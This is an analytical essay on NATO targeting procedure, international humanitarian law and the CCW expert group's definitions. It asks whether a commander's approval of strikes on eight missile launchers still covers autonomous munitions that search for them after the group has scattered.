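# Human approval of targets in autonomous weapons use: whether it still holds after the approved group disperses

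## What does a person approve when approving a target package?

Targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack and which weapon or other means to use. In NATO countries, a commander usually approves a planned attack based on a file, often called a target package. Staff officers assemble the file, and intelligence analysts and lawyers check it. The scope of the authorisation is the set of limits on the commander's approval: which targets, how many, where, until when and under what conditions.

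Time always passes between the approval and the strike, and the target may move in the meantime. A pilot who finds the target gone can radio for instructions, but an autonomous weapon system, which selects and engages targets without further human intervention once activated, can keep searching. If it then finds and destroys a vehicle, someone must be able to say whether the earlier approval covered that strike. The answer depends first on what the commander agreed to.

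### What the file contains

The nearest term in NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) is the target folder, an electronic file that holds the intelligence on a single target and that NATO keeps afterwards as an operational record. Staff prepare a target in stages (basic, intermediate and advanced), and each stage adds entries. By the time a commander decides, a full file holds roughly the following:

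- What the target is, where it is, what it does, and why it matters to the enemy.
- What the enemy would lose with it, and how the enemy might make up for the loss.
- Precise coordinates, and a recommendation on the type and number of weapons.
- An estimate of collateral damage, meaning the unintended casualties and destruction that the attack may cause. The legal scholar Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, stresses that this gives the commander an estimate and no certainty.
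- The features by which a crew or a sensor can recognise the target, along with any data that the chosen weapon needs. For an autonomous weapon these would include a target profile: the stored features against which the weapon compares what its sensors detect.
- Restrictions, if there are any: how or when forces may attack, how long the restriction lasts, and who may lift it.

These entries go out of date at different rates. The description of a missile launcher stays accurate for as long as the enemy uses that model, but its coordinates are useless a few minutes after it starts moving. The collateral damage estimate goes out of date with the coordinates, because analysts calculate it from the target's location, its distance from anything civilian, the weapon and the time of attack.

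### From discovery to the commander's approval

NATO's targeting cycle has six phases. In the first, the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political body, approves broad categories of target, and the joint force commander, who commands the operation, sets objectives within them. NATO calls these categories "target sets", and its examples include air defence forces, missiles, ground forces and the petroleum industry. The term also has a narrower sense, which is the one that matters when an approved group scatters. In this sense, a target set is the people or objects that one particular approval covers, or that a weapon may in fact strike.

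Suppose a drone films a launcher vehicle behind enemy lines. Locating and identifying it is target discovery, which begins the second phase. Analysts develop the target, other intelligence staff check their material for accuracy, and the launcher goes on a list of candidates. During validation, a board of operations, intelligence and legal staff, chaired by the joint force commander or a delegate, then decides whether the launcher is a proper target. Ekelhof lists the questions that come up at this point. Does the target serve the commander's objectives? Is an attack consistent with the law of armed conflict and with the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when troops may use force? Is the target politically or culturally sensitive? What harm to civilians is likely, and what happens if nobody attacks the target?

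A launcher that passes validation goes on the joint target list, or on the restricted target list if the commander attaches conditions to an attack. It is now a valid target, but nobody has approved an attack on it. A nearby hospital goes on the no-strike list.

In the third phase, staff choose weapons and complete the collateral damage estimate. In the fourth, the commander decides. Ekelhof, who spoke with more than fifty military practitioners and watched exercises, describes a board at which the commander hears from legal, political and other advisers and from representatives of the participating services and nations. The commander then approves each target, rejects it, or suspends it, for example because the intelligence is insufficient. Approved targets go on the joint prioritised target list, which NATO defines as a list that "represents a formal order to component commands to engage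 targets". The component commands are the air, land, sea and special forces under the joint force commander. The list also records the proposed means, the component responsible and any restrictions on weapons. It applies for a set period, such as one cycle of air tasking orders, so even an ordinary approval is limited in time.

The components plan and carry out the attack in the fifth phase. In the sixth, staff assess the result and recommend either attacking again or removing the target from the list.

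*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes this sequence as the gradual narrowing of a pool of candidates, with no single moment at which anyone selects the target. A commander who approves a package therefore adopts several earlier judgements: that the object is a lawful target, that the expected harm to civilians is acceptable, that the weapon suits the task and that the attack serves the plan. Different people made those judgements at different times and on different evidence, and a change on the ground can invalidate one without affecting the others.

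### Positive identification

After approval and before a strike, operators must positively identify the target by eye, by electronic sensors or by other technical means. According to NATO, positive identification gives reasonable certainty that "a functionally and geospatially defined entity is a valid military objective", and it has two components, function and location. A bridge can be identified mostly by its location. A launcher that has driven off still has its function, but it is no longer at the location the staff recorded for it.

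The definition can be read in two ways. Read literally, it requires only that the object in view be a valid military objective, so a launcher that nobody had put on a target list could qualify. On Sari's stricter reading, the operator must determine that the object about to be hit is the validated target. NATO's reference to an entity defined by its location gives the stricter reading some support but is not conclusive. The two readings seldom lead to different results for a fixed target, but they do when several vehicles of the same type are driving around the same district.

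NATO uses surveillance aircraft and other sensors to track a moving target continuously until the attack succeeds, partly to maintain the positive identification and partly to watch for civilians nearby. The identification depends on keeping the target in view, so operators have to identify the target again when the track breaks.

### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

The full cycle applies to deliberate targeting, which deals with validated targets that staff know to exist. Some of these targets are scheduled for a particular time. Others are on call, which means staff have planned the attack but set no time for it because the commander expects to locate the target later.

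Dynamic targeting covers targets that turned up too late for the deliberate cycle, or that nobody anticipated, and that need a quick response, usually within the current 24 hours. Staff apply the same kinds of criteria in compressed form. NATO's steps are find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. Final approval comes in the "target" step, after staff have found the object, fixed its position and begun to track it, so the person approving has a current picture of that particular object. For on-call targets, staff plan the attack deliberately and normally carry it out dynamically.

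An autonomous weapon sent after a group that has since scattered disturbs this order. The approval comes first, and finding, fixing and tracking have to happen all over again afterwards, with no human decision between them and the strike. (None of these procedures governs close combat, and none of them limits self-defence. They describe how NATO forces plan strikes, and other armed forces may do it differently.)

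### Who may approve an attack

NATO calls the power to approve an attack on a target "target engagement authority". A commander who holds it may delegate it if the operation plan allows, and NATO generally advises delegating it to the lowest practical level. In close air support, that can be the controller who clears an aircraft to release its weapons. Approval moves to a higher level when the target is more important or the expected harm to civilians is greater. In a sample table for time-sensitive targets, NATO leaves dangerous anti-aircraft missiles to a component commander, reserves launchers carrying ballistic missiles for the joint force commander, and refers attacks on a hostile country's political leaders to the Supreme Allied Commander Europe. The North Atlantic Council sets the level of collateral damage it will permit in an operation. Commanders below it hold authority up to some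 part of that level, and a target that exceeds a commander's limit goes to a superior. Each country can also refuse to let its forces take part in a given attack.

The launcher entries in the sample table show how much an authorisation can depend on circumstances. They refer to loaded launchers, and they call for immediate attack if the vehicle is within range of NATO forces or key infrastructure. A launcher no longer fits the entry once it has fired its missile.

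### Weapons that search and software that advises

Official definitions of an autonomous weapon system, several of which Sari compares, are similar. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines it as a system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross uses nearly the same definition, as does the chair of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE), which works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The chair's draft of June 2026, however, refers to systems that "identify, select, and engage" a target.

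The word "select" overstates what autonomous weapons do. People specify in the target profile what kind of target the weapon should look for, and the weapon searches for an instance of it. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun in service since 1980, works this way against missiles and aircraft approaching a ship. Sari expects autonomous weapons to keep performing only the last tasks in the targeting process for the foreseeable future, because a munition carries far less computing power and information than a headquarters.

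The US directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A munition sent against eight identified vehicles looks semi-autonomous at launch. If the vehicles scatter and the munition then attacks whatever fits its target profile, it behaves like an autonomous weapon, even though its hardware is the same.

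Decision-support software applies no force itself. Project Maven, a US military programme, uses image recognition to mark objects in drone video and satellite pictures for human analysts. At least one person has to make a decision between the software's output and an attack, though Sari warns that this sometimes shrinks to confirming the output. Such software may well help to fill a target package, but the human approval then comes after the machine's work, not before it as with a weapon that searches for targets itself.

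### Lawful and authorised

The law of armed conflict governs every attack, whoever approved it. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The principle of precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to spare civilians, including verifying the target beforehand.

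Throughout its procedures, NATO separates the question of whether the law permits an attack on an object from whether anybody with the authority to do so has approved that attack. It warns that calling something a "target" does not mean that forces may lawfully attack it, and it requires a legal assessment before any engagement. Conversely, a target on the restricted list remains a valid military target even while the restriction forbids an attack. Commanders' guidance may be stricter than the law but never more permissive.

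Whether an attack was lawful is a separate question from whether it was authorised. A soldier who destroys an enemy tank against orders has attacked a lawful target without authorisation, and a commander's signature cannot make it lawful to bomb a building that turns out to be a school full of children. Arguments about autonomous weapons often confuse the two questions, typically by treating a hit on a genuine military vehicle as proof that the strike stayed within human approval. Such a hit is evidence only about lawfulness, and even then it doesn't show that the attack was proportionate or that the attacker took the required precautions.

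### An invented example

The following case is invented. At 06:00 a commander approves an attack on eight missile-launcher vehicles, which stand in a box measuring 2 km by 2 km. The package describes the vehicles and the box, estimates the civilian harm from an attack there, and recommends autonomous munitions. At 06:10 the vehicles scatter. At 30 km/h, a launcher in the middle of the box needs two minutes to reach its edge. At 06:40 the munitions arrive and begin to search, and they will strike without asking anyone again. Among the things they may find are these four:

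- **A tracked member.** This is one of the eight, and a drone has kept it in continuous view since the approval. Its identity is as certain as the track is good. Its surroundings are new, and the estimate of civilian harm in the package does not describe them.
- **A refound member.** This too is one of the eight, but the sensors lost it when the group scattered and a launcher has now come into view again. In the example it is an approved vehicle. The people and machines involved may have no means of knowing that.
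- **A newcomer.** This launcher is of the same type and belongs to the same enemy, but it was never part of the group. It is very probably a military objective. Nobody considered it at 06:00.
- **An approved vehicle in changed circumstances.** There is no doubt that this is one of the eight. It now stands beside an occupied clinic, or its crew is climbing out to surrender. Beside the clinic, the expected harm may be excessive, and it may also exceed what the commander had the authority to accept. If the crew is surrendering, the law protects people who were lawful targets half an hour earlier.

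A target profile based on the launcher's outline and engine heat could match all four vehicles, and a munition that relied on the profile alone could attack any of them.

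## Does the approval cover particular vehicles, a group or a type of target?

The target package in the example describes eight launchers in a box. A commander who signs it may be approving an attack on those eight vehicles, on the missile unit they belong to, or on launchers of that model in that place. At 06:00 nobody has a practical reason to ask which. The possible readings can be labelled as follows:

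- **List approval** covers named objects: launchers 1 to 8, wherever they are.
- **Group approval** covers whatever belongs to an identified group, for instance the battery that the eight launchers make up.
- **Category approval** covers anything of a given type in a given area, here any launcher of this model inside the box.

The labels are a way of sorting cases, not legal terms. A real order can mix them, for example by naming eight vehicles and adding any launcher that joins them.

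### The same eight at 06:00, different ones at 06:40

If the eight vehicles make up one whole battery and are the only launchers in the box, the approval covers the same eight at 06:00 under all three readings.

By 06:40, the three kinds of approval no longer cover the same vehicles. List approval still covers the original eight. Group approval covers the vehicles that belong to the battery now, which could be seven if the enemy has moved one to another unit, or nine if a replacement has arrived. Category approval covers the launchers now in the approved area. If that area is still the 4 km² box, it may contain none of the original eight, because a launcher that left the middle of the box at 06:10 and kept up 30 km/h could be 15 km away. Someone with the authority could enlarge the area to include the dispersed launchers, but a circle with a radius of 15 km covers about 700 km² and could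 take in launchers that never had any connection to the battery.

In the table, "yes" means only that the vehicle fits the approval's description of the target. The other limits, such as the time allowed and the civilian harm the commander accepted, still apply.

| What the munition finds | List approval | Group approval | Category approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracked member | Yes. The track shows which vehicle it is. | Yes, if the group still exists after scattering. | Only inside the approved area. |
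| Refound member | Yes, but someone or something has to establish that it is one of the eight. | Yes, if the group still exists, but membership needs establishing. | Only inside the approved area. Whether it was one of the eight makes no difference. |
| Newcomer | No. | No, unless it has since joined the group. | Yes, inside the approved area. |
| Approved vehicle in changed circumstances | Yes, but the strike may breach another limit or the law. | Yes, if the group still exists, with the same problem. | Yes inside the area, with the same problem. |

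The problem in the bottom row is the same whether the approval covers particular vehicles, a group or a type of target. Whether a clinic is next to the launcher or its crew is surrendering doesn't depend on which vehicle it is, so choosing a different reading of the approval can't justify the strike.

The readings also can't be ranked simply from strict to lax. Category approval is the only one that covers a newcomer outright, but also the only one that stops covering a tracked member when it drives out of the box. Limiting the number of strikes doesn't remove the difference between category and list approval. If the commander allows eight strikes, eight munitions could destroy eight newcomers, which a category approval would authorise and a list approval would not.

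If a package doesn't say what the approval covers, NATO's procedure suggests that it covers the particular vehicles listed, since staff keep a folder on each target and the commander decides on the targets individually. The commander's approval of the munition, even knowing that it recognises launchers only by type, is a weak defence for a strike on a launcher that arrived later. Approving a weapon does not mean approving everything it can hit, and staff estimated the civilian harm for eight vehicles in one box.

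The commander's purpose is a better argument for category approval, but it doesn't show that this commander gave it. If the aim was to stop missile launches from the district, a ninth launcher matters as much as the other eight, so a commander might want to approve the whole category. But a commander who wanted that could easily write an order that covers every launcher in the district.

### What official definitions count as a human choice

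US Directive 3000.09 makes much the same distinction. It classes a weapon as "semi-autonomous" only if the weapon is intended solely for individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Under list approval the operator selects individual targets, and under group approval a specific group. Category approval does neither, so a weapon sent out on that basis is autonomous.

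Much depends on the word "intended". Suppose an operator launches at 06:05, believing that the eight will still be in the box when the munition arrives. The operator intends it for those eight, so the weapon arguably remains semi-autonomous even if it goes on to hit a newcomer by mistake. An operator who knows before launch that the vehicles have scattered, and that the munition cannot tell them from other launchers, can hardly claim the same intention. (The word might instead refer to what the designer intended, in which case the operator's knowledge would make no difference.)

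The GGE has argued for years about the verbs in its definition. In 2015 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) used "select" to include searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target. The GGE's first agreed conclusion, in 2019, listed identification, selection and engagement separately, joined by "or". The Chair's draft of May 2025 cut the list to selecting and engaging, on the view that selecting includes identifying.

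At the next session, in September 2025, the missing word "identify" was among the most debated issues, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. Many delegations liked the definition without it because it offered fewer loopholes. Others held that identifying and selecting are separate phases of targeting and worried that omitting the word would blur the line between autonomous weapons and other weapons. The Chair restored "identify" in December, so a system must now identify, select and engage a target on its own to meet the definition.

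A definition that requires an autonomous weapon to both select and attack its targets excludes missiles that only carry out a person's decision. Critics object that it could also exclude a system whose operator approves, without properly checking, every target the machine proposes.

"Identify" can mean two things. In a 2025 background paper, the Chair distinguished recognising the intended specific target from matching a general description to some object that the system encounters. If the approval covers a list of particular launchers, a munition would have to do the first, which is harder, to stay within the approval by its own means. It would have to tell launcher 3 from every other launcher of the same model. A target profile based on outline and engine heat supports only matching, so the munition could identify a vehicle as a launcher but not as one of the approved launchers.

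Sari would take "identify" back out of the definition and read "select" broadly, because people always do part of both tasks before the weapon is active. He thinks the definition should depend on which tasks people complete beforehand and which they leave to the system. This is the more useful approach for scattered vehicles. In the example, people finished choosing the eight at 06:00 but left a further task, choosing which launcher to hit at 06:40, to the munition.

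### The wording of subparagraph 1A

The GGE came closest to this division of tasks in subparagraph 1A of its rolling text, the working draft that the Chair revises between sessions. The subparagraph sets out which human decisions take a weapon out of the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS). Its wording changed repeatedly:

- **September 2025.** Under a forerunner of the subparagraph, a weapon could count as autonomous even if an operator had set the targets it was to engage.
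- **18 December 2025.** Subparagraph 1A appears in the CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025). A weapon can still be autonomous if an operator sets "the parameters of the target(s)". There is no exclusion yet.
- **5 March 2026.** A redraft adds an exclusion for cases in which a person "chooses the specific target(s) to be engaged by the system".
- **5 June 2026.** The exclusion now applies when the personnel behind the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". If they determine only a set of potential targets, or the characteristics of such a set, the weapon stays within the definition.
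- **August 2026.** The Chair suggests putting "specific" before "group of targets" as well. On 31 August he issues another paper of suggestions on this paragraph alone, which UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists among the session's documents.

The March wording describes a list. The word "group" first appeared in June, and it could mean that personnel determine a group without picking out each member.

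The exclusion very probably survives in the final report of September 2026. When he opened the last session, the Chair explained that in July he had moved the June text into a draft final report (United Nations, 2026), where the subparagraph became paragraph 25(a). On 3 September he asked delegates not to touch paragraph 25 because he was still thinking about it (United Nations, 2026). The next day, hours before the GGE was due to finish the report, he put the paragraph on the screen and explained the phrase "specific group of targets" (United Nations, 2026). The GGE adopted the report by consensus that day, as he later told the committee preparing the treaty's review conference (United Nations, 2026). The sources cited here are software-generated transcripts, not official records, so their wording may not be exact.

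The main definition changed. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) quotes the final report as describing systems "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" and adding that they do so in a way that results in loss of life. This remains a working description, and Turkey stated before adoption that it regarded the paragraph as descriptive and as not prejudging future understandings.

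Neither the US definition nor the GGE's determines whether a strike was authorised. A commander who approves attacks on every launcher in an area has also authorised a strike on any launcher that arrives later, even though the weapon is autonomous. If the commander approved only the eight, a strike on a new arrival is unauthorised, and would be even if a pilot had fired the missile by hand.

### What holds a group together

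Under both definitions, a human can choose a group as the target. A group of vehicles might be defined by their unit, their shared location or their type. Which of these defines the group determines whether the approval still holds after the vehicles scatter.

Delegations argued about this at the GGE's last session when they debated where to put the word "specific". The Chair had proposed "specific group of targets", but others, including the ICRC, Panama and Colombia, preferred "group of specific targets". In the United Nations (2026) transcript of the debate, Bangladesh gives the clearest reason. It said that a system might identify individual targets within a broader category under the Chair's wording, whereas "group of specific targets" makes clear that a human has determined each target in the group. Bangladesh was in effect asking for list approval. South Korea agreed with the Chair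 that "specific" would be redundant before "targets", though it could also accept a general understanding of what the phrase meant.

The wording of the exclusion matters because a weapon it removes from the definition also escapes the limits that the rest of the text would place on autonomous weapons. In a working paper for the session, the ICRC (2026) called the definition the foundation of all the provisions that follow it and urged states not to narrow it.

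The text of 4 September still had the Chair's word order, but he added an explanation. He said that a specific group of targets means a grouping that the personnel themselves have determined, for example "a particular formation that the personnel identified". It does not include a category or class within which the system determines which objects to engage.

So being of one type is not enough to make vehicles a group. The remaining possibilities are that they belong to the same unit or that they are in the same place, and the Chair's example fits both. In military usage, a formation can be an organised body of troops or an arrangement of vehicles on the ground, such as a column on a road. When the eight launchers scatter, they lose that arrangement within minutes but may still belong to the same unit.

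There is a good case that the group still exists after its vehicles disperse. A missile battery has a commander, communications and a task, whether its vehicles are side by side or 15 km apart. Crews may scatter so that they can keep operating as a battery. If scattering dissolved the group, an enemy could end any group approval by driving for a few minutes. The Chair's explanation also refers to a determination of the group that personnel had already made at 06:00, which the enemy cannot undo by dispersing at 06:10.

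The argument that the approval does not cover particular vehicles starts from what the personnel knew. In the example, they saw eight vehicles of one model in one place and had no registration numbers. Once the vehicles leave that place, the munition can identify them only by model. It then operates as if the commander had given category approval, whatever the commander meant.

Ireland raised a related worry in the debate, that the operator's assessment of the specific target or group degrades as a system operates for longer and ranges further. For that reason, Ireland saw the exclusion as a loophole and supported a Brazilian proposal to add to it. Panama also supported the proposal, describing it as a reference to the moment and circumstances of the attack. New Zealand wanted delegations to read the exclusion narrowly if they kept it at all. The Chair did not mention time, distance or dispersal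 when explaining "specific group of targets" on 4 September.

Sari's reason for the exclusion also weakens once the vehicles scatter. He argues that when a weapon is sent against a unique, preselected target at a known location, people have done all the selecting before activation, and the weapon only carries out the strike. After 06:10 the vehicles' locations are no longer known, except for those a drone has followed.

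Both sides of this argument can be right. The battery may well still exist as a unit after its vehicles disperse, but a munition attacks that battery, rather than launchers in general, only if something in its search distinguishes the battery's vehicles from others. A continuous drone track of each vehicle could do that, as could a radio signal that only this battery transmits, if the munition could detect it. A munition that searches by outline and engine heat alone cannot make that distinction.

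An enemy does not necessarily escape attack by driving off, because the commander can approve a new attack, or can approve a category of target at the outset and have staff assess the attack on that basis. But a commander who approves eight particular vehicles cannot treat that as permission to destroy any eight that turn up.

### How a munition can start making its own choice

States that favoured a narrow definition were worried about homing missiles already in service. Some of these lock on after launch, so the operator fires before the missile's seeker has found the target. In a 2025 paper to the GGE, which Sari quotes, the United States said that operators generally fire when they expect the weapon to find and lock on to the intended target. The missile need not be able to recognise that particular target, because the operator chooses it by knowing roughly where it is and expecting the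 seeker to find it there.

Anti-radiation missiles home in on radar emissions. When a crew fires the American AGM-88 HARM at a particular air-defence radar that they have already chosen, the missile uses the emissions only to improve its aim, so Sari does not count it as an autonomous weapon. Lundgren and Wood list anti-radiation missiles among the decades-old weapons that a US-style definition includes, and they consider this a sign that the definition is too broad. They differ from Sari partly because they are classifying a kind of weapon, while Sari's judgement depends on the crew having chosen one radar before firing.

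The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, also attacks radars, but a crew can launch it without knowing where any radar is. It flies to a preset area and circles there, comparing the emissions it picks up with a stored library of hostile air-defence signals. When it finds a match, it dives on the source, but it aborts the attack if the radar switches off before impact. According to one account that Sari cites, it can search for two and a half hours, whereas a HARM's flight is short.

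The Harpy is designed for approval by category. People decide that hostile air-defence radars are the target, and the weapon finds the particular radar. The approval also covers a radar that arrives later, as long as the commander approved every such radar in the area. If the commander meant only one battery's radars, the Harpy cannot keep to that limit unless those radars emit a distinctive signal or are the only ones there.

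The munition in the launcher example can start out like the HARM and end up like the Harpy. Suppose it is programmed to search an assigned area and attack the first object that matches the profile. If it had arrived at 06:05, every match in the area would have been one of the eight approved launchers. It would have selected which to hit first, but people had already chosen the eight. At 06:40 it searches a wider area that holds both approved launchers and unapproved vehicles that have since arrived. The same program now determines whether it destroys an approved vehicle or an unapproved one.

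"Target set" can mean the vehicles that the approval covered or the vehicles that the munition could strike. At 06:05 these were the same vehicles, but once the area contains other launchers of the same model, the munition can strike more than the commander chose. Sari makes the same point about lock-on after launch, arguing that if the operator widens the release settings so that the seeker may lock on to any member of a class within a search area, the weapon starts to become one that selects its own targets. In the example, the enemy's dispersal makes that wider search necessary.

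One objection is that the munition's status cannot change in this way if the definition is based on capability. The Chair insisted on 4 September that the test is what a system can do, not its purpose or primary function. On that view, the munition could find and attack launchers by itself all along, so it was an autonomous weapon at 06:05 too. But the exclusion depends on what the personnel determined for a particular attack, and the Chair also asked delegations to read the paragraph as a whole. The most natural reading of the two together is that capability brings the munition within the definition, and the human choice of a specific group excludes it for that attack. Neither the exclusion nor the Chair's explanation of it settles whether the exclusion can stop applying while the munition is in the air.

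A user can also deliberately change whether an approval covers a particular target or a type of target. The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb from the Israeli company Rafael that recognises targets by comparing its camera image with features it has learned. According to Rafael's statements from 2019, which Sari cites, the pilot selects a type of target during flight and allocates a particular target to each weapon. Rafael said that the user's own policy and rules of engagement determine whether a weapon that cannot find its allocated target may attack something else. The company mentioned automatic selection of a secondary target as a possible later upgrade.

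Suppose the pilot allocates one such weapon to each of the eight launchers, and the weapon meant for launcher 3 cannot find it. The user's policy could require the weapon to abort, permit it to attack another of the original eight, or permit it to attack any launcher of that model. A list approval would cover an attack on another of the eight, even though the pilot had allocated a different weapon to that launcher. But if the weapon cannot tell launcher 5 from a newcomer, permission to attack another of the eight has the same effect as permission to attack any launcher of that model. The staff officer who writes that policy may then have replaced the commander's list approval with a category approval without the commander's agreement.

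## What does the law require to be checked again before the strike?

Before the commander approved the attack at 06:00, staff had concluded that the eight launchers were lawful targets and that strikes inside the box would not cause excessive harm to civilians. By 06:40 the launchers have moved, and the munitions may encounter others that nobody has assessed. Most of the rules on what an attacker must check again are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. These rules apply to the object a weapon is about to hit and to whoever is near it at that moment, regardless of any target package or approved list.

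### The four elements of target verification

Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that its objectives are military and that the Protocol does not otherwise forbid attacking them. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it would give a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A missile launcher contributes by its nature, while a farm lorry does so only through its use, for example while it is carrying missiles.

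The article leaves open how attackers should go about verifying a target. Sari finds four elements implied in it:

- **Gathering information** about the object and the situation around it.
- **Assessing the reliability** of that information, including how recent it is and whether the enemy could have faked it.
- **Legal characterisation**, which means deciding whether the object is a military objective that no rule protects.
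- **Individuation**, which means confirming that the object about to be struck is the one to which the other checks relate.

In the example, it was easy to identify each of the eight vehicles while they stood in the box. Once they scatter, any vehicle that no sensor has followed can no longer be identified as one of the eight. The legal characterisation lasts much longer, because a launcher is still military equipment after it has driven 15 km. Because that part of the verification still holds, people could wrongly treat all of it as finished at 06:00.

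Suppose a launcher comes into view at 06:40. The attacker can link it to the existing file by showing that it is one of the eight. Alternatively, the attacker can treat it as a new target, gather information on this vehicle, assess and characterise it, and keep hold of it until the strike. Either course can satisfy Article 57. Individuation in the legal sense therefore doesn't require that anyone approved the vehicle, or had even seen it before. It requires checks that relate to this vehicle and not merely to vehicles like it. (The US Department of Defense's manual, as Sari reports, calls for confirmation that the object is in fact the intended target. That sounds stricter, but an attacker can form a new intention about a new target.)

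Attackers must do what is feasible to verify a target, but they need not guarantee the result. When states negotiated the Protocol, they rejected a draft that would have obliged attackers to "ensure" that their objectives were military, which the British delegation considered unrealistic. Feasible precautions are those that are practicable in the circumstances, including the danger to the attacker's own forces and other demands on scarce drones. An attacker who checks carefully and still hits a lorry by mistake may have complied with the duty, but making no feasible checks breaches it even if the target turns out to be a real launcher.

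Checking a target again can become infeasible just when an autonomous weapon is most attractive. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes fictional battles that states can use to examine such problems. According to UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy*, it contains 43 scenarios, each with a list of legal questions that are deliberately left unanswered. In scenario AIR-304, a supply convoy approaches a mountain pass where steep terrain will hide it from overhead observation. In one variation, only autonomous systems can feasibly attack the convoy after it has entered that terrain.

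Article 57 doesn't require the attacker to make checks that are impossible inside the pass. But the attacker may fire only if the remaining checks leave little enough doubt about what is there. Striking before the convoy reaches the pass, while people can still see it, may be a feasible precaution.

### Why the duty attaches to one object and lasts until the strike

Sari argues that the duty attaches to the particular person or object that force will be directed at. He writes that knowing mobile rocket launchers are military objectives as a class doesn't settle whether a sensor has detected a launcher or a lorry.

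He supports this with the article's wording, which refers to "the objectives to be attacked", and with earlier drafts, which required attackers to make sure that objectives were "duly identified". He also cites judgments of the Yugoslavia tribunal. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, the appeals chamber looked at who had been the target in each incident and refused to infer from the character of the zones that attacks there were lawful. In the case of Pavle Strugar, over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the trial chamber looked for credible intelligence of a military target there and found none.

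These cases concerned attacks on civilians, and none involved a weapon that searches for its own target. But the judges' reasoning makes it hard to defend a strike on the grounds that the area was full of launchers.

For some targets, checking the category arguably also checks the object. When the Harpy correctly matches a hostile radar's signal, for example, the match also establishes what the weapon is about to hit. The argument is weaker for a launcher that the munition recognises by outline and engine heat, since a decoy with a heater inside can imitate both. According to Sari, Denmark's military manual calls for several types of information, preferably independent of one another.

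The duty also continues until the strike. Staff who validate a target days or weeks earlier know it as a file, and verification is complete only when somebody or something matches that file to the object on the ground. The duty doesn't rest solely on the commander who signed. Under the UK manual, responsibility for precautions extends from commanders-in-chief down to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative, provided the person has some discretion over how the attack is carried out. An officer who knows at 06:30 that the group has scattered, and could still hold back the munitions instead of launching them, has that discretion.

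The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper updated in 2026, puts the assessment earlier than Sari does. Users must judge in advance every strike the weapon could make, throughout the area and for as long as it is active. They must also allow for all reasonably foreseeable and relevant changes between activation and strike. Sari and the ICRC disagree about who may make the checks and when, but both require the object to be a military objective when the weapon hits it. On the ICRC's view, the commander must plan for mobile launchers to disperse, because that is among the most foreseeable changes in war.

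### Military manuals on old approvals

Three national manuals, all of which Sari cites, deal with approvals that have gone stale.

The UK manual requires staff to review target lists constantly in light of new information. Its example is an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the formation using it has deployed elsewhere, even though the building is still at the listed coordinates. The launchers, by contrast, keep their military character when they move, but they are no longer at the listed coordinates. A munition aimed there would hit an empty field, or whatever had since moved into it.

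Under the Danish manual, the attacker must still verify a target that is on an approved list. Sufficiently current intelligence must support the listing, and the attacker must keep reassessing it until the attack. In the example, approval at 06:00 is not evidence of what is in front of the munition at 06:40.

The **Norwegian manual** is more specific about attacks on people. In a planned operation, the attacker must locate the right person and identify them again after losing sight of them, or if their location is in doubt for some other reason.

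The reason for this last rule determines how far it extends to vehicles. Suppose intelligence officers have established that a man in civilian clothes is an enemy commander, and observers then lose him in a market. If they next see a man dressed like him, the clothes don't show that this man is a lawful target. The case for attacking the commander rests on who he is, so losing track of him removes the basis for the attack.

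A purpose-built launcher is different because its construction shows what it is. An attacker who loses track of one and then finds one has to establish under Article 57 that the vehicle is a launcher and that it is in enemy hands, but not whether it is launcher 3 or launcher 5.

A vehicle that is a target only because of its use is much more like the man in the market. In scenario Land-102 of the UNIDIR compendium, a convoy includes two military cargo trucks, two armoured vehicles and an unknown number of commercial vehicles, one of which carries specialised munitions or air-defence components. Nobody can say conclusively which one. The convoy mixes with civilian traffic, and surveillance sometimes loses it. If analysts identified the right commercial vehicle and then lost it behind a village, they would have to identify that same vehicle again, because an identical one might be carrying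 civilian goods. If they lost the armoured escorts, they would only have to recognise them as enemy armoured vehicles.

The Norwegian rule's purpose suggests that it extends to vehicles whose status depends on facts a sensor cannot detect from outside, and hardly at all to vehicles whose status is visible. The manual does not say this itself. The Danish rule supports much the same conclusion, because it covers objects as well as people and requires intelligence recent enough to support the attack.

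### When there is doubt

Article 50(1) requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian when in doubt. Article 52(3) creates a similar presumption for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses and schools, when it is unclear whether the enemy is using them for military action.

The presumption concerns doubt about whether a target is a military objective. If a munition has found either launcher 3 or a newly arrived launcher of the same model, it is uncertain whether the approval covers the strike, but the presumption doesn't apply because both vehicles are military objectives. It matters if the shape under the trees could be either a launcher or a timber lorry.

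States disagree about how much doubt is too much. Sari sets out the positions:

| Source | Standard |
|---|---|
| ICRC commentary of 1987 | Even slight doubt requires the attacker to seek more information |
| United Kingdom | The target gets the benefit of "substantial doubt" |
| Norway | It must be more likely than not that the target is lawful |
| France and Spain | Reasonable certainty |
| United States | An honest and genuine belief held in good faith, and not mere speculation |

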